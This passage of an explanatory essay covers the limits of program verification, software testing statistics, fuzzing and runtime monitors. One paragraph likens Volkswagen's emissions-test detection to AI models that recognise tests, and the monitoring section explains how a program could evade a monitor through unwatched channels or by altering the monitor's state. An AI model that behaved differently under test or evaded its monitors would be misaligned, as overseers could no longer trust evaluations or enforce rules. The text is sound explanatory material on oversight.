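It can't do so for every program because of the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, for any reasonable time limit, some yes-or-no questions have an algorithm that finishes within the limit but none that is substantially faster. The proof adds a clock to the argument about `contrary`, and Pérez-Acle adapts it to checkers.

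Suppose a checker is always right about whether a program performs the forbidden operation within T steps. Let d be a program that runs this checker on d's own text. If the verdict is "safe", d performs the forbidden operation, and if the verdict is "unsafe", d stops without performing it. If the checker finished early enough for d to act within T steps, either verdict would be wrong. The checker must therefore take so long on d that d can't act within the limit, which makes "safe" the right answer.

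How close this comes to T depends on how efficiently d can run the checker. The general bound in Pérez-Acle is a fixed fraction of T, and the fraction depends on the checker. In his simulations, running one step of another program takes one step, so a correct checker needs almost the whole limit. He built a version of d against each of eight checkers, at eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit took T + 1 steps and was right every time. A checker that ran it for half the limit was wrong every time, and so was one that searched the text for the forbidden operation. The text of d was a few hundred characters long at every limit.

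So if a check done before running a program is much faster, for every program, than running it in an isolated environment for the full time, the check must sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

The same applies to programs with limited memory. A checker could in principle run such a program until it stops or repeats a state. But a checker that is right about every program using m bits of memory needs roughly m bits too, and on some programs it needs a number of steps comparable to 2^m, the number of possible states.

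### What remains possible

The halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out a method that works for all programs, but they don't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, often with a method that Turing described in 1949. They look for a non-negative whole number that gets smaller with every round of a loop. Such a number can't fall forever, so the loop must end.

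We can prove that binary search stops by counting the elements left to search. Each round discards at least the middle element, so an array of n elements needs at most n rounds. (The true figure is far lower, but the proof doesn't need it.) The proof covers every array, provided that the midpoint calculation doesn't overflow.

A program can also go a long time without a known proof of safety before someone finds one. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to the claim that a certain search never finds anything. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Anthropic's Claude model, published what he says is a proof, written in Lean so that a computer can check it. According to Portfolio's *Történelmi pillanat* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked it on his own machine but expects mathematicians to need years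 to study it in depth. If the proof holds, a program that does something forbidden only if the search finds something would be provably safe.

However, for any reliable set of axioms, some programs run forever but can't be proved to do so. If every program that runs forever had such a proof, a computer could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it never halts. The machines whose behaviour set theory can't settle are examples.

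A stronger set of axioms may still settle statements that a weaker set can't, and something similar is true of checkers. For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the checker never passes. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A sound checker can't accept any such proof, so the search never ends and the program never does the forbidden thing. Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can therefore conclude that the program is safe. They could add it to the list of programs that the checker passes, but there would then be another safe program that the enlarged checker never passes.

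Automatic tools handle undecidability by sometimes answering "unknown". SV-COMP (2026), an annual competition for verification tools, ranked PROTON first, UAutomizer second and AProVE third at determining whether C programs stop. The 2025 scoring favored answering "unknown" over guessing, because a tool earned two points for correctly reporting that a program stops and none for "unknown", but lost 32 for reporting that a program stops when it can run forever.

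*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the 2,328 termination tasks from that year. OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly always right, with F1 scores of 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for programs that can run forever (an F1 score of 1 means no misses or false alarms). But when it correctly reported that a program can run forever, it gave a valid description of an endless run only about 41% of the time. A good record of predictions is useful, but without a proof nobody can tell which predictions are wrong. All the tasks have known answers, so none is as hard as Antihydra.

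Another option is to restrict the language. If the number of rounds in every loop must be fixed before the loop starts, every program stops. Binary search fits this restriction because it never needs more rounds than the list has items. But some questions about programs in such a language are still undecidable, such as whether a function returns 0 for every input. A programmer can write a function that takes n, simulates p on x for n steps, and returns 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This function always finishes, but it returns 0 for every n exactly when p runs forever on x, so a general method for answering the question would also solve the halting problem.

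If a system has few enough states, a computer can check them all. Pérez-Acle did this for all 2,744 possible systems of one simple type with three states, and found that 1,850 were safe and 894 were not. For larger systems and ordinary programs, a sound check can still be practical if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. The simplest such check passes only systems that don't contain the forbidden operation. It passed 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five, because it rejects systems that contain the operation but can never reach it. Programmers who know the checker's rules can often rewrite a safe program that it rejects into a form that it accepts.

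## Testing: what a record of passed tests shows

Most developers test their code and never restrict their language or rewrite the code to satisfy a sound checker. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence".

He had in mind a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 1.8 × 10^16. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would only ever multiply a tiny fraction of these pairs, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to multiply every pair correctly.

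A computer that checks a billion cases a second could now test every pair in about 208 days. But programs now use larger numbers too. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the same computer would need about 10^22 years to try them all, which is about 700 billion times the age of the universe.

Dijkstra's remark is slightly too strong, as the newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. If a function has few enough inputs, a tester can try them all. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which the same computer can test in just over four seconds. If a function's result depends only on its input, a passed test shows that the function is correct for that input. It is harder to infer from passed tests how the function handles inputs that nobody tried. Dijkstra's answer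 was to look inside the program and reason about its structure. Someone who can't do that, or hasn't, can still draw a statistical conclusion from the tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw inputs at random from those the program will meet in use, and each input has the same probability p of making it fail. The chance that the program passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. How large could p be before a clean record became surprising, in the sense of having less than a 5% chance? To find the limit, set

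(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after n passes and no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Three thousand passes, for example, put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000.

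The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this program has a 95% chance of having a lower failure rate, because that chance also depends on how reliable there was reason to think the program was before testing. The tests must also be independent. Running the same test 3,000 times on a deterministic program gives no more evidence than running it once.

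For many purposes, 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in a million is good enough, and testers can get there. The rule also applies to hours of operation, and there the numbers soon become hopeless:

| Target (failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy running | With 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10^−7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
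| 10^−9 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is a real target for civil aircraft, which are supposed to have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this requirement leaves out software faults, and argue that exempting software is unreasonable when engineers quantify every other risk. They don't think the target is excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

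That figure implies about 10^8 flying hours for the whole fleet. If all 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 × 10^−8 failures per hour, which is still thirty times the target. Passengers would have to rely on the software for those 30 years before even this evidence was available.

Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result in a different way. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of 1,000 more and a one in ten chance of 9,000 more. Other evidence, such as the record of the team that wrote the program, can make the observer more optimistic at the start. But to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that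 the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer essentially has to believe it before the testing starts.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a 10^−9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure among them would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and Butler and Finelli say budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such a system.

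Testing is more practical for programs that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the same target takes only 16 days of testing. This doesn't help with aircraft, because a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, but it may help with a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that the shutdown system at Sizewell B in England needed a failure probability of no more than 10^−7 each time it had to act. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million simulated emergencies without a failure, which is less than a year of testing at one a second.

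Littlewood and Strigini complain that people cite them for a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as 10^−4, which they never proposed. The limit depends on the system and the budget. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore adds that safety standards may cause engineers to miss this chance, because a standard is unlikely to require something that is impractical in other cases.

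### Repairs and spare versions

Developers fix the faults that testing reveals, but the improvement slows as testing continues, which limits how far they can extrapolate from it to claim a lower failure rate than the tests alone would support. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that its developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The improvement slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

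Butler and Finelli tried the extrapolation on six experimental programs. For one of them, the trend suggested that developers would reach the aircraft target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Another way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. Littlewood and Strigini accept that extra versions improve reliability, though by much less than they would if the versions failed independently. If failures were independent and each version failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers use this method successfully against worn-out hardware, but software faults come from human reasoning, and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program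 ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. Showing by testing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

### Fuzzing and the chance of something new

*Fuzzing* is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs, usually to find crashes. The simplest fuzzers produce random data. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and makes small changes to it to produce more inputs. It can therefore get past checks that random data would almost never pass.

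A fuzzer needs little help because a machine can easily recognise a crash. But it still has to produce an input that triggers the bug, and some bugs need very unusual inputs. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that when Anthropic's Claude model turned existing fuzz tests into formal proofs, the bugs found included one in an image decoder that needed an input of almost 64 megabytes.

Suppose a fuzzer has run for a week and found nothing. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme treats the question of whether it is worth running for another week as a problem from ecology. A biologist catching butterflies wants to know how likely the next one is to be a new species. For a fuzzer, a species can be any kind of behaviour a tester chooses to distinguish, such as a particular path through the code.

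The *Good-Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing developed with the statistician I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next input will follow a new path through the program. It is the number of paths that exactly one input has followed, divided by the total number of inputs. If a million inputs have produced 20 such paths, the chance is about 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. The method works because each input can be treated as if it were the next one. If we set aside each of the million inputs in turn and compare it with the rest, exactly 20 will have followed a path that no other input did.

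If the fuzzer has found no crash so far, a crash would be new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes an error. In the example, this bound is weaker than the rule of three, which gives 3 in a million. The estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop fuzzing, because it falls as new behaviour gets rarer.

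The estimate is less reliable than it looks for very rare events. *STADS* cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n. With a million inputs, this allows a typical error of up to 1 in 1,000, which is fifty times the estimate. However, *STADS* reports that in practice the method comes close to the best any such estimator can do. The reasoning also requires all the inputs to come from the same random source, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes what it generates as it learns.

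### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure always applies to a program in a particular environment, and say that nobody knows how to convert it for another environment.

For example, if Dasdan's 9,566 tests of binary search had been a random sample of real searches, they would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 3,200. That would have been true in the 1980s, and it is probably true now, since hardly any searches involve more than a billion elements. But the same program could fail nearly 100% of the time for a company that searches arrays of that size every day.

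A low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of security, because attackers search for inputs that make the software fail. Suppose a function of one 64-bit number fails on one input in a billion. Random testing would probably need hundreds of millions of tests to find a failure, and ordinary users might never encounter one. But about 18 billion inputs make the function fail, and an attacker needs only one of them. An attacker who can read the code may find one without running any tests.

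Tests can also fail to resemble use because the program detects that it is being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

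More laboratory tests would have made no difference, because a program that always behaves well under test will pass 3,000 tests as easily as three, whatever it does elsewhere. Engineers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test. AI models that can recognise a test pose the same problem.

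### Recognising a wrong answer

A test counts as passed if its *test oracle* detects nothing wrong. The oracle is whatever judges the result, which may be a person, a second program or a written rule. Suppose it detects only a fraction q of the failures. Then n passes show that the rate of detected failures, p × q, is below 3/n, so the failure rate p is below 3/(nq). If the oracle detects one failure in ten, 3,000 passes show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. If it detects none, the passes put no upper limit on the failure rate.

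Drug trials that report no side effects raise the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for such trials, but also says to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In software, the oracle matters more as computers get faster. Butler and Finelli warned that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that simulation had made very long tests feasible, which left the oracle's trustworthiness as one of the main sources of doubt.

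A tester can judge many answers with little effort by checking that each has a general property, instead of comparing each with a known answer. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues illustrate this with sorting in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. An ordinary test checks that sorting [1, 3, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. A property-based test generates lists automatically and checks that every result is in order. This covers far more cases, but the test has to check the right property. A function that always returned an empty list would pass their example, because an empty list is in order. Checking that the result also contains the same items as the original list would catch this error.

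Maaz and colleagues had Claude use names, comments and documentation to work out what properties the code in more than 100 Python packages should have, and then test for them. This produced 984 bug reports, and 56% of the 50 they checked by hand described real bugs. One was in NumPy, a library for numerical work, where a function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. Another report concerned a function for the date of Easter, which gave a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers, who alone could say what the correct answer was, replied that the function was right because the date came from a different calendar.

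In December 2026 Anthropic published a comparison that helps separate finding a bad input from recognising a bad answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the set-up. The researchers took 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. Nine came from the database SQLite, and the rest from software that decodes images or compresses data. Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before the bugs were fixed and looked for each bug by four methods, with three attempts at each. In half the trials the researchers also told it which rule the code broke.

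Two of the methods rely on reading the code. In code review, the model reads the code and tests for possible bugs. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the code follows its rule and looks for the point where the argument fails. The other two methods are fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and uses a solver to find inputs that lead to a given result.

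| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model suspected from reading the code |

When the model used methods based on reading, it was mainly missing the rule. Knowing the rule wasn't enough for fuzzing, which found only one bug even when the model knew what a wrong answer would look like. The choice of bugs probably put fuzzing at a disadvantage. Developers have fuzzed SQLite heavily for years, so the bugs that fuzzing finds easily are likely to be long gone, and a set of logic bugs leaves out the plain crashes that fuzzing is best at finding.

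The results for reading may be inflated, because some of the bugs could have been in the model's training data. Anthropic asked nine models about the 21 bugs without showing them the code, and there were nine bugs that none of the models recognised. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found five of those nine by code review without the rule, and ten of the other twelve. Memory may explain some of the ten, but it can't explain the five.

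The researchers also used the repaired code as an oracle, and counted a bug as found if an input gave different results in the old code and the repaired code. Real testers don't have this advantage when they look for unknown bugs, because there is no repaired code to compare against.

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system called CODE-AUGUR that combines the two kinds of method. A language model reads the code, infers the rules and writes them into the program as assertions, which are checks that stop the program if a rule fails. A fuzzer then tries to make an assertion fail, favouring inputs that come closer to doing so. A wrong answer that would have gone unnoticed now stops the program, which a fuzzer can easily detect. On two sets of bugs, CODE-AUGUR found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other AI systems for the same task. The rules are still the model's guesses, so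 a failed assertion may mean the guess was wrong, as with the date of Easter. The assertions stay in the source code and continue to check the program after its release if the developers leave them switched on.

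## Monitoring: which properties can be judged by watching a run

An assertion that developers leave enabled after release is a small monitor. It checks the runs that users cause, so it avoids the problem of tests that don't resemble real use. But a monitor covers only one run at a time, and only the part that has already happened, so it can judge some properties but not others.

### Safety and liveness

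In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider defined both exactly in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops.

- A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that is already beyond repair, so that every possible continuation also breaks it.
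- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that meets it.

"The program never reads outside its array" is a safety property, because nothing the program does later can undo an out-of-bounds read. "The program eventually answers" is a liveness property, because a program that has run for a year without answering could still answer tomorrow.

Many useful properties are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. "Binary search returns the right answer" requires that the program never return a wrong answer, which is safety, and that it eventually return something, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that for every property P of single runs, there are a safety property S and a liveness property L such that a run meets P exactly when it meets both S and L.

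To prove this, let a run meet S if each of its finite beginnings has some continuation that meets P. S is a safety property, because a run that breaks S has a beginning with no continuation that meets P, and every continuation of that beginning also breaks S. Let a run meet L if it either meets P or breaks S. L is a liveness property, because every finite beginning has a continuation that meets L. If some continuation meets P, it also meets L. If none does, every continuation breaks S and therefore meets L. A run that meets both S and L must meet P, because a run that meets L without meeting P breaks S. Conversely, a run that meets P meets both S and L.

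For binary search, this construction gives S as "never returns a wrong answer" and L as "returns some answer". A proof can establish both properties, but a monitor can detect violations only of S.

### A monitor with two states

Fifteen years later, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each step a program is about to take and can stop the program. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, which might prevent a downloaded program from leaking what it has read. If the rule concerns one secret file, the monitor needs two states and starts in the state "not read".

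| Monitor's state | Program is about to read the secret file | Program is about to send a message | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not read | Allow, change to "read" | Allow | Allow |
| Read | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

Here is what the monitor does with one program:

| Step | What the program is about to do | Monitor's state | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send "hello" | Not read | Allow |
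| 2 | Read a public file | Not read | Allow |
| 3 | Read the secret file | Not read | Allow, change to "read" |
| 4 | Add two numbers | Read | Allow |
| 5 | Send "hello" | Read | Stop the program |

The program tries to send the same message at steps 1 and 5, and the monitor treats the two attempts differently because of what happened in between. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, however long the run. Other safety properties need more, such as Schneider's example of a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. To enforce that rule, the monitor has to store a total that may grow without limit. Schneider doesn't expect this to matter in practice, because the rules real systems enforce need little memory.

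Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Because the program might stop at any moment, the monitor can't allow an unacceptable beginning, even if later steps could make the run acceptable. If it rejects a run, it must also do so after a finite number of steps. Any property that can be enforced under these two conditions is a safety property.

He illustrates the limit with a seller who takes payment in advance. A monitor can enforce the rule that, once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except deliver. But the seller can obey this rule by doing nothing, and a monitor that can only stop the seller cannot force a delivery. A monitor that can also hold back or add actions can enforce more rules. For example, it could hold the payment until the goods arrive, if the seller is willing to deliver first.

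### Met, broken and not yet known

A monitor that reports on a run, instead of stopping it, needs three verdicts. The property is *met* if every possible continuation of the run meets it, *broken* if every possible continuation breaks it, and *not yet known* otherwise. For a program that is still running, the verdicts a monitor can reach depend on the property:

| Property | Can the verdict become "met"? | Can it become "broken"? |
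|---|---|---|
| The program never sends a message after reading the secret file | No | Yes |
| The program eventually sends an answer | Yes | No |
| The program logs in, and sends nothing before it does | Yes | Yes |
| The program eventually answers every request | No | No |
| The program answers every request within 60 seconds | No | Yes |

The monitor's verdict on the fourth property stays at "not yet known" for as long as the program runs, however well or badly the program behaves. If a server has received a thousand requests and answered them all, the next request might still wait forever, so the monitor can't confirm the property. It can't report a violation either, even if a server has ignored a request for ten years, because the server could still answer that request tomorrow and every later one promptly.

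Adding a deadline, as in the last row, turns the liveness property into a safety property. Rushby explains this with an Airbus A340 that was flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its engines stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was giving the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them to the pumps. The backup system didn't take over because it was meant to do so only if both fuel computers reported failure. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

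"The computer eventually pumps fuel to the engines" is a liveness property, and no monitor could have reported a violation of it. Rushby suggests monitoring a rule such as "the pumps run at least once an hour", which the computer would have violated long before the flight ended. The deadline changes the property, since starting the pumps after 61 minutes violates the new rule but satisfies the old one. This seldom matters, because people who ask for something to happen "eventually" usually need it by a certain time.

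### Secrets and comparisons between runs

Some properties are out of a monitor's reach because they don't concern single runs at all. Consider two programs that can see a secret bit:

| Secret bit | Program A prints | Program B prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose program A always prints 0 and program B prints a secret bit. If the secret is 0, both print 0. Someone who knows how program B works can infer the secret from its output, while program A's output reveals nothing about the secret. A monitor can't tell the two programs apart from this run, even if it sees both the secret and the output, because they differ only in what they would have printed if the secret had been 1.

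*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a condition on a program's whole set of runs. The best-known example is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982 for systems whose users have different security clearances. If you take the commands from any run, remove those from users with high clearance, and run the system on the rest, users with low clearance must see exactly what they saw before. You therefore can't judge one run without knowing what happens in another.

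An example from Clarkson and Schneider shows why no rule about single runs can replace a rule of this kind. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which of the three it chooses. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so an observer can't deduce the secret from the output. If a programmer removes the first two choices, the system always outputs the secret. Every run of the new system was already possible in the old one, so a monitor that accepted all the old runs would accept all the new ones, even though the new system gives the secret away.

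Like secrecy, "the average response time over all runs is less than a second" is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. The usual formal languages for writing specifications can refer to only one run at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduces two that can refer to several.

A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule. If messages are the only way for information to leave, the rule "no message after reading the secret file" guarantees that no message depends on the file. This rule also causes false alarms, as in the run above, where the monitor stopped the program for sending "hello", which revealed nothing.

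Changing the program can avoid this drawback. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, describe a folder containing a file whose existence is secret. The rule is that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this precisely, even if it can read the program's text, because it would have to compare everything the program does with everything it would do without the file. But someone can rewrite the program so that every listing of the folder leaves the file out. Nobody has to find out first whether the program would have reacted to the file, because the rewrite prevents any reaction and otherwise leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

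### Blocking an action instead of predicting it

Monitoring has its greatest advantage over reading a program when the rule forbids a particular action. Programs like `suspect` simulate another program first, and no algorithm can tell from the text of every such program whether it will ever reach the forbidden action. A monitor can enforce the rule without error because it doesn't have to predict this. It lets the simulation run and intervenes only if the program is about to take the forbidden action. If the simulation never finishes, the monitor never intervenes.

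Nor would it make a mistake with the Goldbach program, though nobody knows whether that program will ever find the exception it searches for.

This doesn't conflict with the halting problem, because monitoring is an easier task. A checker that reads the program's text has to determine in advance what the program will do, whereas a monitor only has to recognise the next action. Monitoring also provides less information. A year without an alarm shows that the program has stayed within the rule so far, but not whether it will attempt a forbidden action a minute later.

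Hamlen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a program that must never write to a disk's boot sector, which a computer reads when it starts up. They also compare monitors with checks that accept or reject a program before it runs. A monitor can enforce any rule that such a check can enforce without error, because it can run the same check as the program starts. A monitor can also enforce the boot-sector rule, which no such check can enforce without error. Monitors can therefore enforce strictly more rules than these checks, provided that both have the same information about the program.

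Engineers may still prefer to check a program before running it. Hamlen and colleagues point out that monitors usually slow programs down, and that a monitor may discover a violation so late that someone has to undo half-finished work. For example, a monitor might stop a payroll program before it breaks a rule but after it has paid half the staff. A check before the run would have found the fault before anyone was paid.

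*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) states exactly when a monitor can enforce a rule without error. The monitor is an algorithm that receives a program's past actions and its next one, then either allows the next action or stops the program. It is called *exact* if it stops the program whenever the next action would make the sequence forbidden, and only then. An exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can determine, for every finite sequence of actions, whether the rule forbids it.

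A monitor can enforce a rule exactly if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a sequence of actions is forbidden. A monitor that has such an algorithm can apply it before each action. Conversely, an exact monitor provides such an algorithm. If we give it a sequence one action at a time, it stops the sequence at some point exactly when the sequence is forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a monitor that never lets a violation through must cut short infinitely many sequences that the rule permits.

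To enforce a ban on named actions, the algorithm only has to look for those actions in the sequence. That is not enough if the harm lies in the content of a text. Suppose that a program writes a text one character at a time and then sends it, and that the rule forbids sending any text that would delete the recipient's files if someone ran it as a program. Neither writing a character nor sending a text is harmful in itself, so the monitor would have to determine what the text would do when run before it is sent. No algorithm can do that for every program. Amer and colleagues prove that no exact monitor exists for a rule like this, and they apply a similar theorem to filters on what language models write.

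Moving the monitor sometimes solves this problem. A monitor on the recipient's computer that blocks the deletion of files can enforce that ban exactly, whatever text arrives. Moving the monitor doesn't help if the recipient is a person who reads harmful instructions and follows them somewhere unmonitored. Some rules about texts don't have this problem. A monitor can enforce a list of banned phrases without error, because an algorithm can check any text against it, though the list may be a poor guide to what is harmful.

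### What a monitor needs to enforce a rule

In these results, the monitor sees every relevant action and can always prevent the next one. Real monitors often fall short of this.

Seeing every action is hard because, as Schneider writes, a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The two-state monitor works only if its designers have found them all. If they missed one, a program can read the secret file and send its contents that way without triggering the rule. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish this failure from a lack of computing power, because a monitor with more computing power but the same view of the program would also miss the message. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor. If it could change the monitor's state from "read" back to "not read", it could send the file's contents without triggering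 the rule.

The monitor also has to recognise an action before it happens, so Hamlen and colleagues assume that it can look at least one step ahead. And the bad event has to be something it can prevent. The rule that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a shared printer is a safety property, and a monitor can report every violation. But Schneider shows that no monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. If the limit were 60 program steps, stopping the program would technically enforce the rule, but the person would still be waiting for the printer. Similarly, a monitor could have warned the Airbus crew that the pumps hadn't run for an hour, but stopping the fuel computer wouldn't have moved any fuel.

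Finally, the system needs something safe to do when the monitor intervenes. Stopping is safe for a program that sorts photographs, but not for one that is flying an aircraft. The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems, uses two controllers. One is complex and performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. The other is simple enough to verify and does little more than keep the system out of danger. A monitor lets the complex controller run, but switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not rescue it.

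Suppose that complex software drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and that the simple controller only brakes. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

To prevent a collision, the monitor must switch to braking while the car still has room to stop. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres, but switching at exactly that distance could be too late. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels about 2 metres between checks. If the software might also be accelerating, by up to 2 metres per second every second, the car could reach 20.2 metres per second by the next check and would then need 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to braking if the obstacle is less than about 42.8 metres away.

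As long as the monitor follows this rule at every speed, the car is always in a state from which braking will work. Engineers can prove this invariant knowing only how hard the complex software can accelerate the car, even if that software is a neural network, contains bugs or is under an attacker's control. The monitor will raise some false alarms, because at 42 metres the software may have been about to brake anyway. The guarantee also depends on accurate figures. On a slippery road where the brakes slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, the car needs 100 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes 40 will act far too late.

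Rushby describes a related scheme called recovery blocks, in which a system tries alternative versions of a program in turn, ending with a minimal version that engineers have verified. He also warns that a response can be more dangerous than the fault. In May 1997, the displays on American Airlines Flight 903 went blank while the pilots were trying to regain control of the aircraft. It was rolling by more than 40 degrees a second, and the display system reset itself because it treated this correct figure as implausible. A false alarm that only produced a warning would have done much less harm.

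### Monitors as evidence for certification

Regulators have to decide whether a system is safe enough before people use it, but a monitor produces most of its evidence afterwards. Rushby argues that monitors can still inform this decision. He favours *assurance cases*, in which developers set out their safety claims, their evidence and the argument connecting the two. That evidence can include a working monitor that detects a particular hazard, with a proven response to it. He wants monitors to supplement checks before use, and thinks they matter most for systems that adapt to circumstances nobody planned for, such as major damage to an aircraft, because nobody can test or analyse those responses in advance.

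An assurance case also helps engineers choose what to monitor. A monitor should check the claims that bear directly on safety, such as how much fuel is in the tanks that supply the engines. Rushby expects little from monitoring the detailed requirements for each part of the software. Developers of flight software already test those requirements so thoroughly that the parts nearly always meet them, and serious faults tend to come from the requirements themselves. In the Airbus, monitoring the fuel computers against their detailed requirements would have revealed nothing.

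Monitors can also show when a program's use no longer resembles its tests. Rushby suggests recording the paths that a program takes through its code during testing, and raising an alarm if it later takes an unrecorded one. The alarm may indicate a fault, or only a harmless case that nobody tested. When a harmless case is more likely, he recommends logging the event without intervening.

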